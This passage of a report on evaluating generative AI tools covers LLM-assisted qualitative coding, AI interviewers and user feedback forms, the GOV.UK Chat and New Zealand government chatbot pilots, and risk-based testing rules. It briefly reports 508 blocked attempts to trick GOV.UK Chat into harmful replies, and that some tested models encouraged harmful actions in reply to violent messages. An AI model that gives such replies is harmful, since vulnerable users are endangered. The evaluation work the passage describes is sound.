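A language model can code 200 pages in minutes. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, argue that researchers shouldn't use one for coding. They say that most studies don't report the model, settings or prompts, that commercial models are too opaque to examine, and that checking the output uses up the time saved. A careful check has to look for codes the model missed as well as those it got wrong.

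*The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research* (Kempny, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025, and its figures support part of the first complaint. Three quarters of the studies reported no settings, and 45% didn't say whether the model ran locally, through a website or through a programming interface. But all but one named at least the tool or type of model, and 61% gave some or all of their prompts.

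The review also found that agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%, depending on the task, the prompts and how strictly researchers checked. Models do better with a fixed codebook and tidy text. Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, had ChatGPT sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into 21 policy areas. ChatGPT was right 77.5% of the time with their best prompting method, with a kappa of 0.74. Claimants' half-finished sentences would probably be harder to sort. Newer models should do better than those in these studies, but researchers may still fail to report their settings.

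How much time a model saves depends on the size of the study. In one study in the review, analysis took 11 to 12 minutes per transcript with ChatGPT instead of 240. However, checking for missed cases can take much of that time back. Suppose a model reads 600 passages and gives 40 of them the code "assumes a person checked". An analyst can quickly read those 40 and find that 32 are right. To look for missed cases, she reads a random 100 of the other 560 and finds two. This suggests that the model missed about 11 in total, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39. To narrow that range, she would have to read most of the transcripts herself.

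A researcher with 12 sessions should read every transcript herself, even if she also uses a model. The model is then most useful as an extra check, for example to look for passages that contradict a theme, because she can compare each suggestion with the transcript. When there are thousands of interviews, nobody can read them all, so the team has to estimate the model's errors from a sample and report them.

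### Models that conduct interviews

Anthropic had Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Claude helped write the interview plan and asked follow-up questions, and people analysed the transcripts with AI tools. Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, which shows that they liked the format but not that they gave better answers than they would have given a human interviewer.

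Guven and colleagues tested that more directly by randomly assigning students to a chat interview with either a person or a small AI model. Both used the same interview guide, on how students seek academic help. They analysed 41 interviews:

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
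| Specificity of answers, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected more text mainly because it asked more questions. The difference in specificity wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show the interviewers were equally good, because the data are compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points, which would matter on a five-point scale. The human interviewers weren't experts, and they had to type, so they couldn't use tone of voice or build much rapport. The AI was also limited by its model, which had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

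Larger comparisons are under way. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) used five AI interviewers to repeat three published interview studies with 450 people, in order to compare them with simulated participants.

*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes interviews that participants can start from a link and answer by voice whenever they like, which helps people who can't make an appointment. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them where follow-up questions and emotion aren't central, and for sensitive topics such as money, which people may discuss less frankly with a human interviewer. The benefits team could use one to ask hundreds of claimants what they use the chatbot for. A person should still ask P3 why the link reassured him, because follow-up questions matter most there.

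Interviewing 1,250 people removes some limits of small samples. Twelve interviews would probably miss a view held by 1% of people, but about 12 people in 1,250 should hold it. The team can also compare groups and interview people in many languages.

Interviewing more people doesn't correct for bias in who takes part, however. With 80,508 interviewees, the random sampling error on Anthropic's 67% is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the error from interviewing only Claude users who accepted the invitation could be far larger, and nobody knows its size. Interviewees were also asked about their hopes for AI before their concerns, and that order could have influenced tens of thousands of answers in the same direction. Interviews also record only what people say about their habits, so adding participants doesn't show whether they notice a wrong income limit.

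### When findings expire

A new model version can change which answers are wrong and how convincing they sound. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 and found that expressions of trust and distrust also shifted around major releases.

Trust also changes as people gain experience. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after an 80-minute class on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and again after a 10-day project with it. Average trust rose. After the class, students mentioned Copilot's ability to write code and use the surrounding files. After the project, they stressed that it needs a competent programmer to check and correct it. A trust score alone would not have shown this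 change. The class also taught students how the models behind such tools work, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from using Copilot.

Results can also change as new users join. Bouyzourn and Birch found that students who frequently used ChatGPT trusted it more than those who rarely used it, perhaps because people who already trust a tool use it more. If the first users of the benefits chatbot are enthusiasts, their results may not apply to the claimants who start using it when the phone line closes.

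| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | Expert ratings of a saved set of questions, then a few user sessions if the errors or wording have changed |
| New benefit rules | Reference answers and expert ratings |
| New group of users | Sessions with that group |
| Several months of use | Sessions with experienced users, compared with their logs |

Each finding should include the date and model version, so that a developer reading it a year later can tell whether it still applies.

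### Feedback after release

Between tests, the team can learn from feedback that users send through the tool. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI and found that eight gave users no way to send feedback on the AI. They then asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess feedback forms from eBay and other companies. They also had 13 eBay users try a prototype form while imagining a problem, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer.

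Participants readily used the thumbs-down button for unhelpful answers. But when a problem seemed serious, some skipped the button and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support, because they thought the thumbs only recorded votes. Participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to one answer or to the whole feature.

The preset complaints caused other problems. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and many doubted they could judge whether something was a "legal or copyright issue". Preset lists in existing products often left out harm and bias, so users might not realise that the company wanted to hear about them. Privacy notices often appeared only after someone had clicked thumbs up or down, and some products had already sent the vote by then.

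Frik and colleagues recommend labelled thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons directly below the answer, followed by six to eight optional presets in plain words, "Other" and a text box. They also recommend a separate "Report a problem" option, a few seconds to withdraw feedback, and a short explanation of who will see it. For the benefits chatbot, the presets could include "This looks out of date" and "It got my situation wrong".

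The study tested whether people could use the form. It did not test whether they would choose to use it or whether their feedback would reveal real faults. The participants were between 36 and 70 years old, and a researcher had asked them to report something. In real use, if the tool gives last year's income limit and a claimant believes it, they have no reason to complain and may even click thumbs up.

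App store reviews are another source. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) suggests that they can include the views of casual or frustrated users whom surveys miss, but reviewers also choose to take part and can report only what they notice. The team should therefore tell users that an adviser may read their conversations, then have an adviser read a random sample every month, including conversations that drew no feedback.

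## Two government chatbots tested before release

The benefits chatbot in the earlier examples is imaginary, but two governments have tested similar real ones. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, and its developers tested it for more than two years before releasing it in 2026. New Zealand ran a smaller pilot of an assistant that searches 21 government websites. Both tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds official pages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them.

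### A dozen users, then a thousand invitations

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first version in 2023 to answer questions about running a business. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes five phases, each lasting a couple of weeks. Only officials used the tool in the first three phases. Colleagues from across government tried to make it go wrong, and experts rated its answers. A dozen users then tried it before GDS invited 1,000 more.

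In one of the internal tests, experts rated answers without knowing whether the chatbot or a person had written them. According to the UK Government's AI playbook, the experts agreed closely with one another and rated the two kinds of answer about equally accurate. But the team had chosen typical questions, and real users' questions were probably harder. The playbook reports 80% accuracy in the experiment, which GDS considered too low for public release. GDS also found a few hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), mostly in replies to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

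Of the invited users, 157 answered a survey. Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. GDS also learned that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name, but it didn't report how many. The usefulness ratings couldn't have revealed this problem, because someone who thinks GOV.UK can't be wrong will probably rate a wrong answer as useful too.

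The experiment also couldn't show whether the chatbot was better than the website's search box. GDS told blog readers who asked that it had made no direct comparison because its measures of search satisfaction weren't suitable. The playbook mentions feedback suggesting that users preferred the chatbot to search, but those users had accepted an invitation to try something new.

### Six methods in the web pilot

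In November 2024 GDS put links to a new version of GOV.UK Chat on selected business pages of GOV.UK. *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) explains that experts from the tax authority, HMRC, scored answers during development, and that content designers wrote example answers for comparison. In the pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions.

*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists the six research methods. GDS mostly reports the findings from these methods together, so the last column below describes what each method is suited to finding out.

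| Method | Size | What it adds to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Remote usability tests | 99 people, five timed tasks each | How long people take over the same tasks |
| Diaries, interviews and observation | 15 people for a week, 30 hours of video | What people do after reading an answer, and why |
| Survey | 576 replies, read alongside 2,135 questions | How people rate answers to questions they really asked |
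| Manual scoring | 419 conversations, 1,084 question-answer pairs | How often answers are accurate |
| Usage analysis | 4,764 user journeys | What people do when no researcher is watching |
| Close reading | 29 conversations | How a conversation goes wrong |

The timed tasks are the most likely source of the comparison with search that the first experiment lacked. In *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2025), an official transparency record, GDS reported that the chatbot was faster and easier to use than browsing the site, but only "comparable" to using its search. It gave no times. Five months later, GDS's first headline finding was that the chatbot gives people "a faster way to get answers", based on what users themselves reported. The chatbot may well save time for people who usually browse through menus, but these findings give no reason to think it will for people who use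 the search box.

Some participants said the chatbot had saved them a phone call to a government department. Diaries and interviews are a good way to learn about such benefits, which accuracy scores don't measure. Reading conversations is the best way to learn why people received no answer. It can show that the information existed but the user had phrased the question ambiguously, which a count of unanswered questions can't. GDS noticed such cases in the web pilot and had the chatbot ask clarifying questions. The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

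The published summary does not include percentages from the 576 web surveys or the accuracy of the 1,084 scored answers, the largest scored set from the web pilot.

### How the links and warnings changed

The source links began as a list for the developers, who wanted to see which pages the chatbot had considered relevant. GDS reports in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that users in test sessions followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. The team therefore turned the list into a feature labelled "check this answer", which tells people what the links are for.

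The sessions also showed that users took the pages as a sign that the answer was credible. GDS hasn't published how often users open the links, so it is unclear whether the new label leads them to check answers more or just to trust them more.

The warnings changed more often. GDS first put a short one on the start page, then gave it a page of its own, but neither worked well enough. In the web pilot, the chatbot displayed the warnings as a series of timed messages, and users had to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". The team also rewrote the content after research uncovered three misconceptions:

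- Some users thought that answers would be wrong only if they had asked the question badly.
- Some thought that answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK.
- Others expected to be able to spot any mistake.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably not stop people from expecting to notice those mistakes, so the new messages explained that the chatbot could present incorrect information confidently.

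After these changes, just under 80% of participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. GDS says this is much higher than before, but acknowledges that it had asked the question slightly differently in earlier tests. The new wording could explain some of the increase. Participants who understood the risk may not have been any better at recognising a wrong answer.

The team also tested visual designs, including some deliberately provocative ones. Users took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. GDS gave the web version an avatar and an "experimental" label, partly to set it apart from the rest of the site.

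*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how the team removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages and condensed three introductory messages into one to fit a phone's smaller screen. Before their first chat, app users see three screens covering the chatbot's purpose and scope, the need to check answers, and the use of conversation data. GDS believes the shorter text is just as clear, but it hasn't published a new figure to compare with the 80%. Shorter warnings may be easier to read, but they leave less room to correct misconceptions.

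### The app pilot

For the second pilot, in late 2025, GDS gave 641 people a test version of the GOV.UK app. They asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Researchers reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope, but GDS doesn't say whether the other half were out of scope or not reviewed. If most were out of scope, many users asked for things the chatbot couldn't do.

Researchers also observed 12 people from three user groups. Observation can reveal where people hesitate on a small screen, but with about four people per group, a problem that affects one user in ten has only a 34% chance of appearing in any one group. In a separate study, 144 people rated answers delivered at four speeds. Satisfaction rose when answers came faster, an effect that observers could not have measured by noticing that people seemed impatient. The result is useful because the real chatbot took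 10.7 seconds on average.

In the follow-up survey, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people answered, about 7% of those with access. Even if they were a random sample, the true share who found it useful could be between about 59% and 84%.

These ratings are close to those from 2023, although accuracy had risen considerably. The samples are too small to rule out a real improvement in satisfaction, and the two groups of users were different. But a team with only the surveys would have had little reason to think the chatbot had become more accurate.

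### From 76% to 90% accuracy

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76%, its "earliest benchmark", to 90% across all topics. The playbook gives 80% for the first experiment, which suggests that the starting point depends on which answers experts scored and how. Depending on which starting figure is used, the share of inaccurate answers fell by half or somewhat more.

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes how the team changed the chatbot. The first version gave the model whole web pages, which were sometimes too long for it to process. Later versions split pages into sections, kept the headings with them, and prioritised current, authoritative guidance. The team also added a step that sorted questions by type before the chatbot answered, so that it could treat a greeting or a request for advice differently from a question about the rules.

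GDS checked these changes with automated scores, expert reviews and monitoring of live conversations. It says the most meaningful improvements came from reading outputs closely, not just from metrics. This is plausible, since a drop in a score may not show that the chatbot found the wrong section of a page. But the published figures can't show how much any one change helped, because the underlying model also changed between 2023 and 2025, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and then to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the topics expanded from business to all government guidance.

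GDS also reports that its chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but it hasn't published the scores or its test questions. The Open Data Institute used a public set of more than 22,000 artificial citizen queries to compare general-purpose models' answers with official GOV.UK answers. It found the models' answers generally accurate but sometimes badly wrong. It didn't test GOV.UK Chat, but if GDS published its chatbot's score on these questions, outsiders could check its claim.

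The safety figures have a similar limit, because they can include only attempts that GDS detected. During the two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response and reports that its safeguards stopped them all. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.6%. But an attempt that got past the safeguards might also have gone undetected.

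### What one inaccurate answer in ten means

Under GDS's strict standard, assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. GDS says that inaccurate answers have often covered only part of a question, so the one answer in ten rated inaccurate does not necessarily contain anything made up.

Out of 100 questions within its scope, the chatbot answers 88. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 are accurate and 9 are inaccurate. If two thirds of the inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than false, 6 are incomplete and 3 are false. The two thirds is a guess, because GDS hasn't published the split, even though it scores factual accuracy and completeness separately. The other 12 questions get no answer.

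When the chatbot can't find everything on GOV.UK, its developers want it to give a partial answer that acknowledges the gap. If the guidance doesn't cover lodgers and the answer doesn't say so, the reader has no reason to ask elsewhere. Park and colleagues found that such omissions are hard to notice, so an incomplete answer can do as much harm as a false one.

*AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports the government's estimate that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and that the chatbot could deal with up to half of the queries. If it received 50,000 such questions a day and performed as it did in testing, it would give about 4,400 inaccurate answers. Helpline staff make mistakes too, so the daily increase in errors would be smaller than 4,400, and errors could even fall. The early blind comparison with human answers is the closest GDS has come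 to measuring this change, but it didn't involve helpline staff.

### The evidence at release

In November 2024 the UK Government promised to publish the results of the web pilot after reviewing them. In December 2025 GDS announced that it would release the chatbot based on both pilots (*GOV.UK has entered the chat*, Government Digital Service, 2025). It published its summary of the findings on 16 March 2026 and released the chatbot in the app, without publicity, on 26 March. Outsiders had ten days to examine the evidence before the release, which GDS had already decided on in December.

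The evidence was good enough for a gradual release of a tool that helps people find guidance. GDS had thousands of people try it with their own questions, had experts score the answers, and fixed problems found in its research. But the evidence doesn't show that people can safely act on an answer without checking it, and GDS tells users to check.

The most important gap is that GDS hasn't published how often users caught wrong answers, although it may already have the data for a rough estimate. Even at 90% accuracy, the 1,084 scored answers from the web pilot would include about 108 inaccurate ones. If the logs recorded clicks on links, the team could count how often users opened a source or asked again after those answers. Accuracy by topic would also help, because accuracy could be much lower for benefits or visas even if the average is 90%.

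### After the release

GDS officially launched the chatbot on 14 May 2026. In *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026), it reported that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions since March. It also said performance was the same as in the recent pilot, but gave no accuracy figure for this period. In its July update, *GOV.UK app* (2026), GDS said thousands of people were using the chatbot.

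The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, ran its own test in May and described it in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (LITRG, 2026). Asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return, the chatbot gave what LITRG considered a comprehensive and useful answer. But it also said no capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

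Another answer was harder to classify. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to return their winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating costs. "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment," the chatbot replied. That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but the charge applies when total taxable income exceeds £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the correct guidance. LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line.

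LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% for tax questions, but it notes that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax. It doesn't say how many questions it asked, so its test can't establish an accuracy rate. The test does show that serious errors remained after release, and that a confident opening can undermine a caveat further down. An expert scoring the whole answer might give the chatbot credit for that caveat, but only a session with users can show whether they read it.

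### New Zealand's pilot

New Zealand's team involved far fewer users but prepared its test questions carefully. It ran four rounds of automated testing with 104 questions from 15 agencies. The team wanted real queries from websites, emails and call centres, and had content designers and experts write the ideal answers. People then scored how complete the assistant's answers were and how well it had understood the questions, which proved more efficient than automating the scoring. A language model scored only tone and plain language, using eight true-or-false statements, and the team compared its scores with human ones. This division of work was sensible because model-based graders tend to be weakest at judging correctness.

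*Lessons unlocked* (New Zealand Government) reports that better instructions to the models raised performance by 77% to 115%. These percentages are hard to interpret without the scores. If the scale had a maximum, a score that rose by 115% must have started below 47% of it, so the improvement may reflect a poor start as much as a good result. If the team used the same 104 questions in every round, some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. The pilot's published findings don't include an accuracy rate.

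The team also tested kinds of messages that ordinary test questions would have left out. In feedback on the government's website, it found that some people had entered passport numbers, expressed anger or violence towards the government, or needed mental health support. It wrote test questions based on these messages and asked mental health professionals how the assistant should respond to people at risk. Some of the seven models it tried responded inappropriately to violent or aggressive messages, and even encouraged harmful actions. A satisfaction survey would probably not reveal this, because few participants would send such messages in a study.

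Twenty-six people took part in online interviews, where they could ask the assistant about their own situations, and another 95 tested it remotely without a moderator. In the interviews, researchers could explore people's trust in AI while watching them use the assistant. The remote tests reached more people and put less social pressure on them. One participant commented, "Feels a bit wrong – I don't know why", expressing a kind of unease that a rating would record only as a low number.

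Eighty-five percent of participants said the assistant was more efficient than their previous ways of finding government information. They were comparing it with their memory of websites and phone calls rather than a search they had just done, so the pilot has the same weakness as the first British experiment. The researchers also described themselves as "the face of the New Zealand government", which may have made some interviewees more polite.

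Made-up links and incorrect details reduced users' confidence, while showing sources and admitting uncertainty increased it, "even when answers were not perfect". The New Zealand Government presents this as a success for transparency. It could equally mean that sources made people more willing to accept imperfect answers, and the published results don't show which interpretation is right. The pilot's evidence that people want such a tool, and that the choice of model matters for safety, is stronger than its evidence that the assistant was ready for the public. The government itself calls for more research on how models can represent it appropriately.

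Neither government has published a test in which researchers showed users an answer that the researchers knew was wrong. GDS could run a small, inexpensive one. It could show a dozen app users the winter fuel answer, give them an invented second income that takes their total income above £35,000, and see who reads past the word "No".

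## What rules and guidance require at each risk level

GOV.UK Chat explains who can get a benefit but doesn't decide claims. A tool that decided claims would normally need stronger evidence before release. Regulators and standards bodies set risk levels for such uses by how likely they are to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Some of their requirements are law and others are voluntary, but few specify how many people should try a tool or how well they have to do.

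### How a use gets its risk level

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines risk as a measure that combines an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same definition, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*.

Hall and Atherton (2024), in *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, combine the two in a matrix adapted from older NIST guidance:

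| How often harm happens | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 times a year | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| 1 to 10 times a year | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Less than once a year | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Less than once in 10 years | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

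Moderate impact includes significant harm to individuals, and high impact includes deaths. Suppose one in 5,000 answers from the benefits chatbot leads someone to miss an appeal deadline and lose their home, a moderate impact. In a pilot with 2,000 questions a year, this would happen about once every two and a half years, so the risk would be low. If the whole city asked 100,000 questions a year, it would happen about 20 times a year, and the risk would be moderate. If a hospital used the same model to summarise drug doses, and fatal mistakes were equally common, the risk would be high.

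The team needs to know the likelihood of harm before it has run the tests that would reveal it, so the first risk classification is largely a guess. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above one in 5,000 takes about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. It is safer to base the first classification on the worst plausible harm and revise it as evidence comes in.

### Classes and dates in the EU AI Act

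The AI Act spares teams most of this calculation because legislators have already sorted uses into classes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels:

| Level | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, apps that make fake nude images of people | The Act bans the use |
| High | Sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan | Providers have to meet requirements on testing, instructions and human oversight |
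| Limited | Most chatbots | People have to be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | The Act adds no specific requirements |

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that explains the income limit to claimants probably belongs in the limited-risk class, but the same model would be high-risk if officials used it to assess claims. A chatbot that tells a claimant "You qualify" is harder to classify, because it applies the rules to an individual case without deciding the claim. A team in an EU city would need legal advice before releasing a chatbot that says this.

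The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. Legislators postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI |
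| 2 December 2026 | The bans added in 2026, and the marking of generated content by tools already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the listed high-risk uses, such as assessing benefit claims |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the risk management and human oversight duties for the listed uses stayed the same.

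One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that providers can follow to be presumed compliant. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers preparing for 2027 therefore have to work out their own test methods for now.

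### Thresholds set in advance

Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. For example, a provider might measure the share of answers that experts mark as correct and set a threshold of 95%. The article sets no figures, so the provider has to choose and defend them.

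Twelve think-aloud sessions can't show that a tool meets such a threshold, but enough expert ratings can. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of answers are correct, the team needs 59 answers with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two. These numbers come from the exact binomial calculation, which the rule of three approximates when there are no errors. The answers have to be independent and respond to a random sample of real questions.

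The same arithmetic applies to users. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of officials would accept a particular wrong answer, the team would need to test 29 randomly chosen officials if all reject it, or 46 if one accepts it. This test measures a rate, even if the sessions look like ordinary qualitative ones.

Qualitative evaluation is more useful before the team sets its thresholds. Article 9(6) also requires testing to identify the most appropriate measures for managing risks. For example, sessions could show that officials stop reading after the first line. The team could then put the exceptions first and measure the share of officials who notice them. Article 9 also requires providers to consider the likely context of use and the knowledge, experience and training they can expect from the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). Interviews and observation at work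 are good ways to learn about these.

### Instructions, oversight and disclosure

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight arrangements. A provider could test the instructions by asking a few benefits managers who have read them which claims they wouldn't use the system for. If they answer wrongly, the instructions need rewriting. The accuracy figures must be measured, and experts can check whether the described limits match the errors they have found.

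These instructions are meant for the city rather than the claimant. Article 14 likewise concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits and to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Awareness of automation bias is easy to test but may not achieve much. An official can define the bias correctly in an interview and approve a wrong recommendation ten minutes later. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how the Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers and deployers, because the causes of automation bias don't follow that division. For example, a provider controls the screen an official sees, while the deployer decides how many cases she has to finish in a day. A session with planted errors should therefore use the deployer's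 normal workload. It would be a small test, but it would examine officials' behaviour as well as their knowledge.

Article 50 applies more widely. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The postponement didn't affect this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The notice has to be clear, accessible and in place by the first interaction. A researcher can learn a lot about this in a few sessions by asking "Who or what wrote this answer?" and by including screen-reader users, who may never reach a notice at the bottom of the page. But a notice could satisfy Article 50 without correcting the more dangerous belief that someone at the city has checked the answer.

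### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives qualitative testing a larger role. Its 2016 guidance on human factors, which covers how people use devices and make mistakes with them, focuses on critical tasks. These are tasks that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not done. The FDA defines them by the severity of harm because the probability of use errors is very hard to estimate, and some errors only become apparent when researchers watch people use the device.

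In the final test, representative users perform the critical tasks with the finished design, under realistic conditions and with the training real users would get. The guidance recommends at least 15 people in each distinct user group, so a device for both nurses and patients would need at least 30. Researchers record use errors, close calls and difficulties, then ask participants what happened.

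The manufacturer analyses each error in the test to find its cause, the harm it could do and whether a design change would reduce the risk. The test has no general pass mark. An error by one nurse in 15 may require a redesign if the nurse misreads a dose because two numbers look alike, whereas an error by five nurses may not matter if they only open the wrong menu first.

A usability test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten. But if none of the 15 makes a particular error, its true rate could be as high as 18%. The FDA therefore doesn't treat this test as proof that a device gives accurate results. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it separates performance validation, which measures how well the device works, from usability evaluation, which examines whether users can find, understand and apply the information they need.

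A generative tool's answers vary, so a manufacturer using this method would need fixed answers for critical tasks, including some that experts know to be wrong.

### NIST's profile and its pilot

NIST's generative AI profile is voluntary and doesn't assign specific tests to each risk level. It lists over-reliance and automation bias among the risks organisations should manage, and recommends "structured public feedback" to check whether a tool works as intended. Organisations can also use this feedback to help verify other measurements and decide whether to approve a release.

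The profile divides this feedback into three kinds. Focus groups, small user studies and surveys are less structured and more common early in development. Field tests with large groups can provide estimates of how likely harms are. For red-teaming, the profile suggests that experts and members of the public can work together, for instance by having experts refine prompts the public wrote.

NIST (2025) later combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot with three kinds of task: planning a trip, planning a meal and learning about a television series without spoilers. Model testing used fixed prompts, such as a request for a burger recipe that was safe for someone with a nut allergy. Field testers asked for whatever they wanted. The report gives example scores for one application on each task, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning a greater risk that the application wasn't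 valid and reliable:

| Task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each kind of test gave the highest score for a different task. The scores come from partly different questions, so small differences mean little. But a team that had done only model testing would have viewed the television application much more favourably.

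Each field-testing score averages trained annotators' judgements with users' own ratings. Annotators scored the risk higher than users did for the meal task (3.56 against 2.03) but lower for television (3.58 against 5.00). Averaging hides this disagreement, so a team using the method should report both scores. Field testers also rated the statements "I trust the application" and "I can rely on the application", but NIST sensibly left those ratings out of the scores.

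### The British framework

Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, sets out a voluntary framework developed by a group of government testers. It has nine modules:

1. Data and input validation
2. Functionality
3. Bias and fairness
4. Explainability and transparency
5. Robustness and adversarial testing
6. Performance and efficiency
7. Integration with other systems
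8. User acceptance testing and ethical review
9. Monitoring after release

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) explains that teams choose and combine tests according to the type of system, its use and its risk. A typing assistant that corrects spelling needs lighter checks than a tool that diagnoses illness, which may need an external audit. But even the lighter checks should cover every relevant aspect of quality, so if a low-risk tool gives explanations, the checks should include them.

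For explainability, the framework combines technical tools with expert review and checks of whether users understand. User acceptance testing is the last step before release. One example result is that users found explanations confusing in three cases out of ten, and the framework lets each department decide whether that is acceptable.

Boban also recommends tracking how often staff override the AI's decisions, since a high rate may indicate distrust or poor performance. A low rate is just as ambiguous unless experts have rated the decisions that staff accepted.

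### California's form for state agencies

California's state agencies must complete a risk assessment when they buy, renew or build a generative AI tool. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) has three risk levels. If the system, the data and the business process fall at different levels, the agency applies the highest. The levels reflect how severe the consequences could be, but not how likely they are.

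As a result, the same grammar checker can be low-risk for a public leaflet and high-risk for a letter that contains a claimant's name and income. The benefits chatbot would be at least moderate-risk because the form lists public-facing chatbots at that level. It would be high-risk if it processed claimants' personal details.

If a tool contributes to decisions but uses no personal or confidential data, the use is moderate risk, though it can be low risk if a qualified expert has validated the original source. This exception doesn't apply to a tool that leads to decisions about services for residents, which remains at least moderate risk. The scale sets no minimum number of outputs for the expert to check, so two agencies could reach the same low rating with very different amounts of evidence.

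At moderate and high risk levels, agencies have to complete a second part of the form, explaining how people will know they are dealing with AI, how people can correct or appeal an error, and how the agency will find false statements. They also have to confirm that a person verifies the output's accuracy. This is practical for a letter that an official reads before posting it, but hard for a chatbot that answers claimants immediately. One of the form's suggested safeguards, a curated set of validated answers to common questions, would partly solve this.

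The form also suggests having experts approve outputs and testing with diverse groups of users to improve accessibility and ease of use. It doesn't set a sample size or a pass mark for either. Completed forms are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check what evidence an agency relied on.

### Hall and Atherton's three steps

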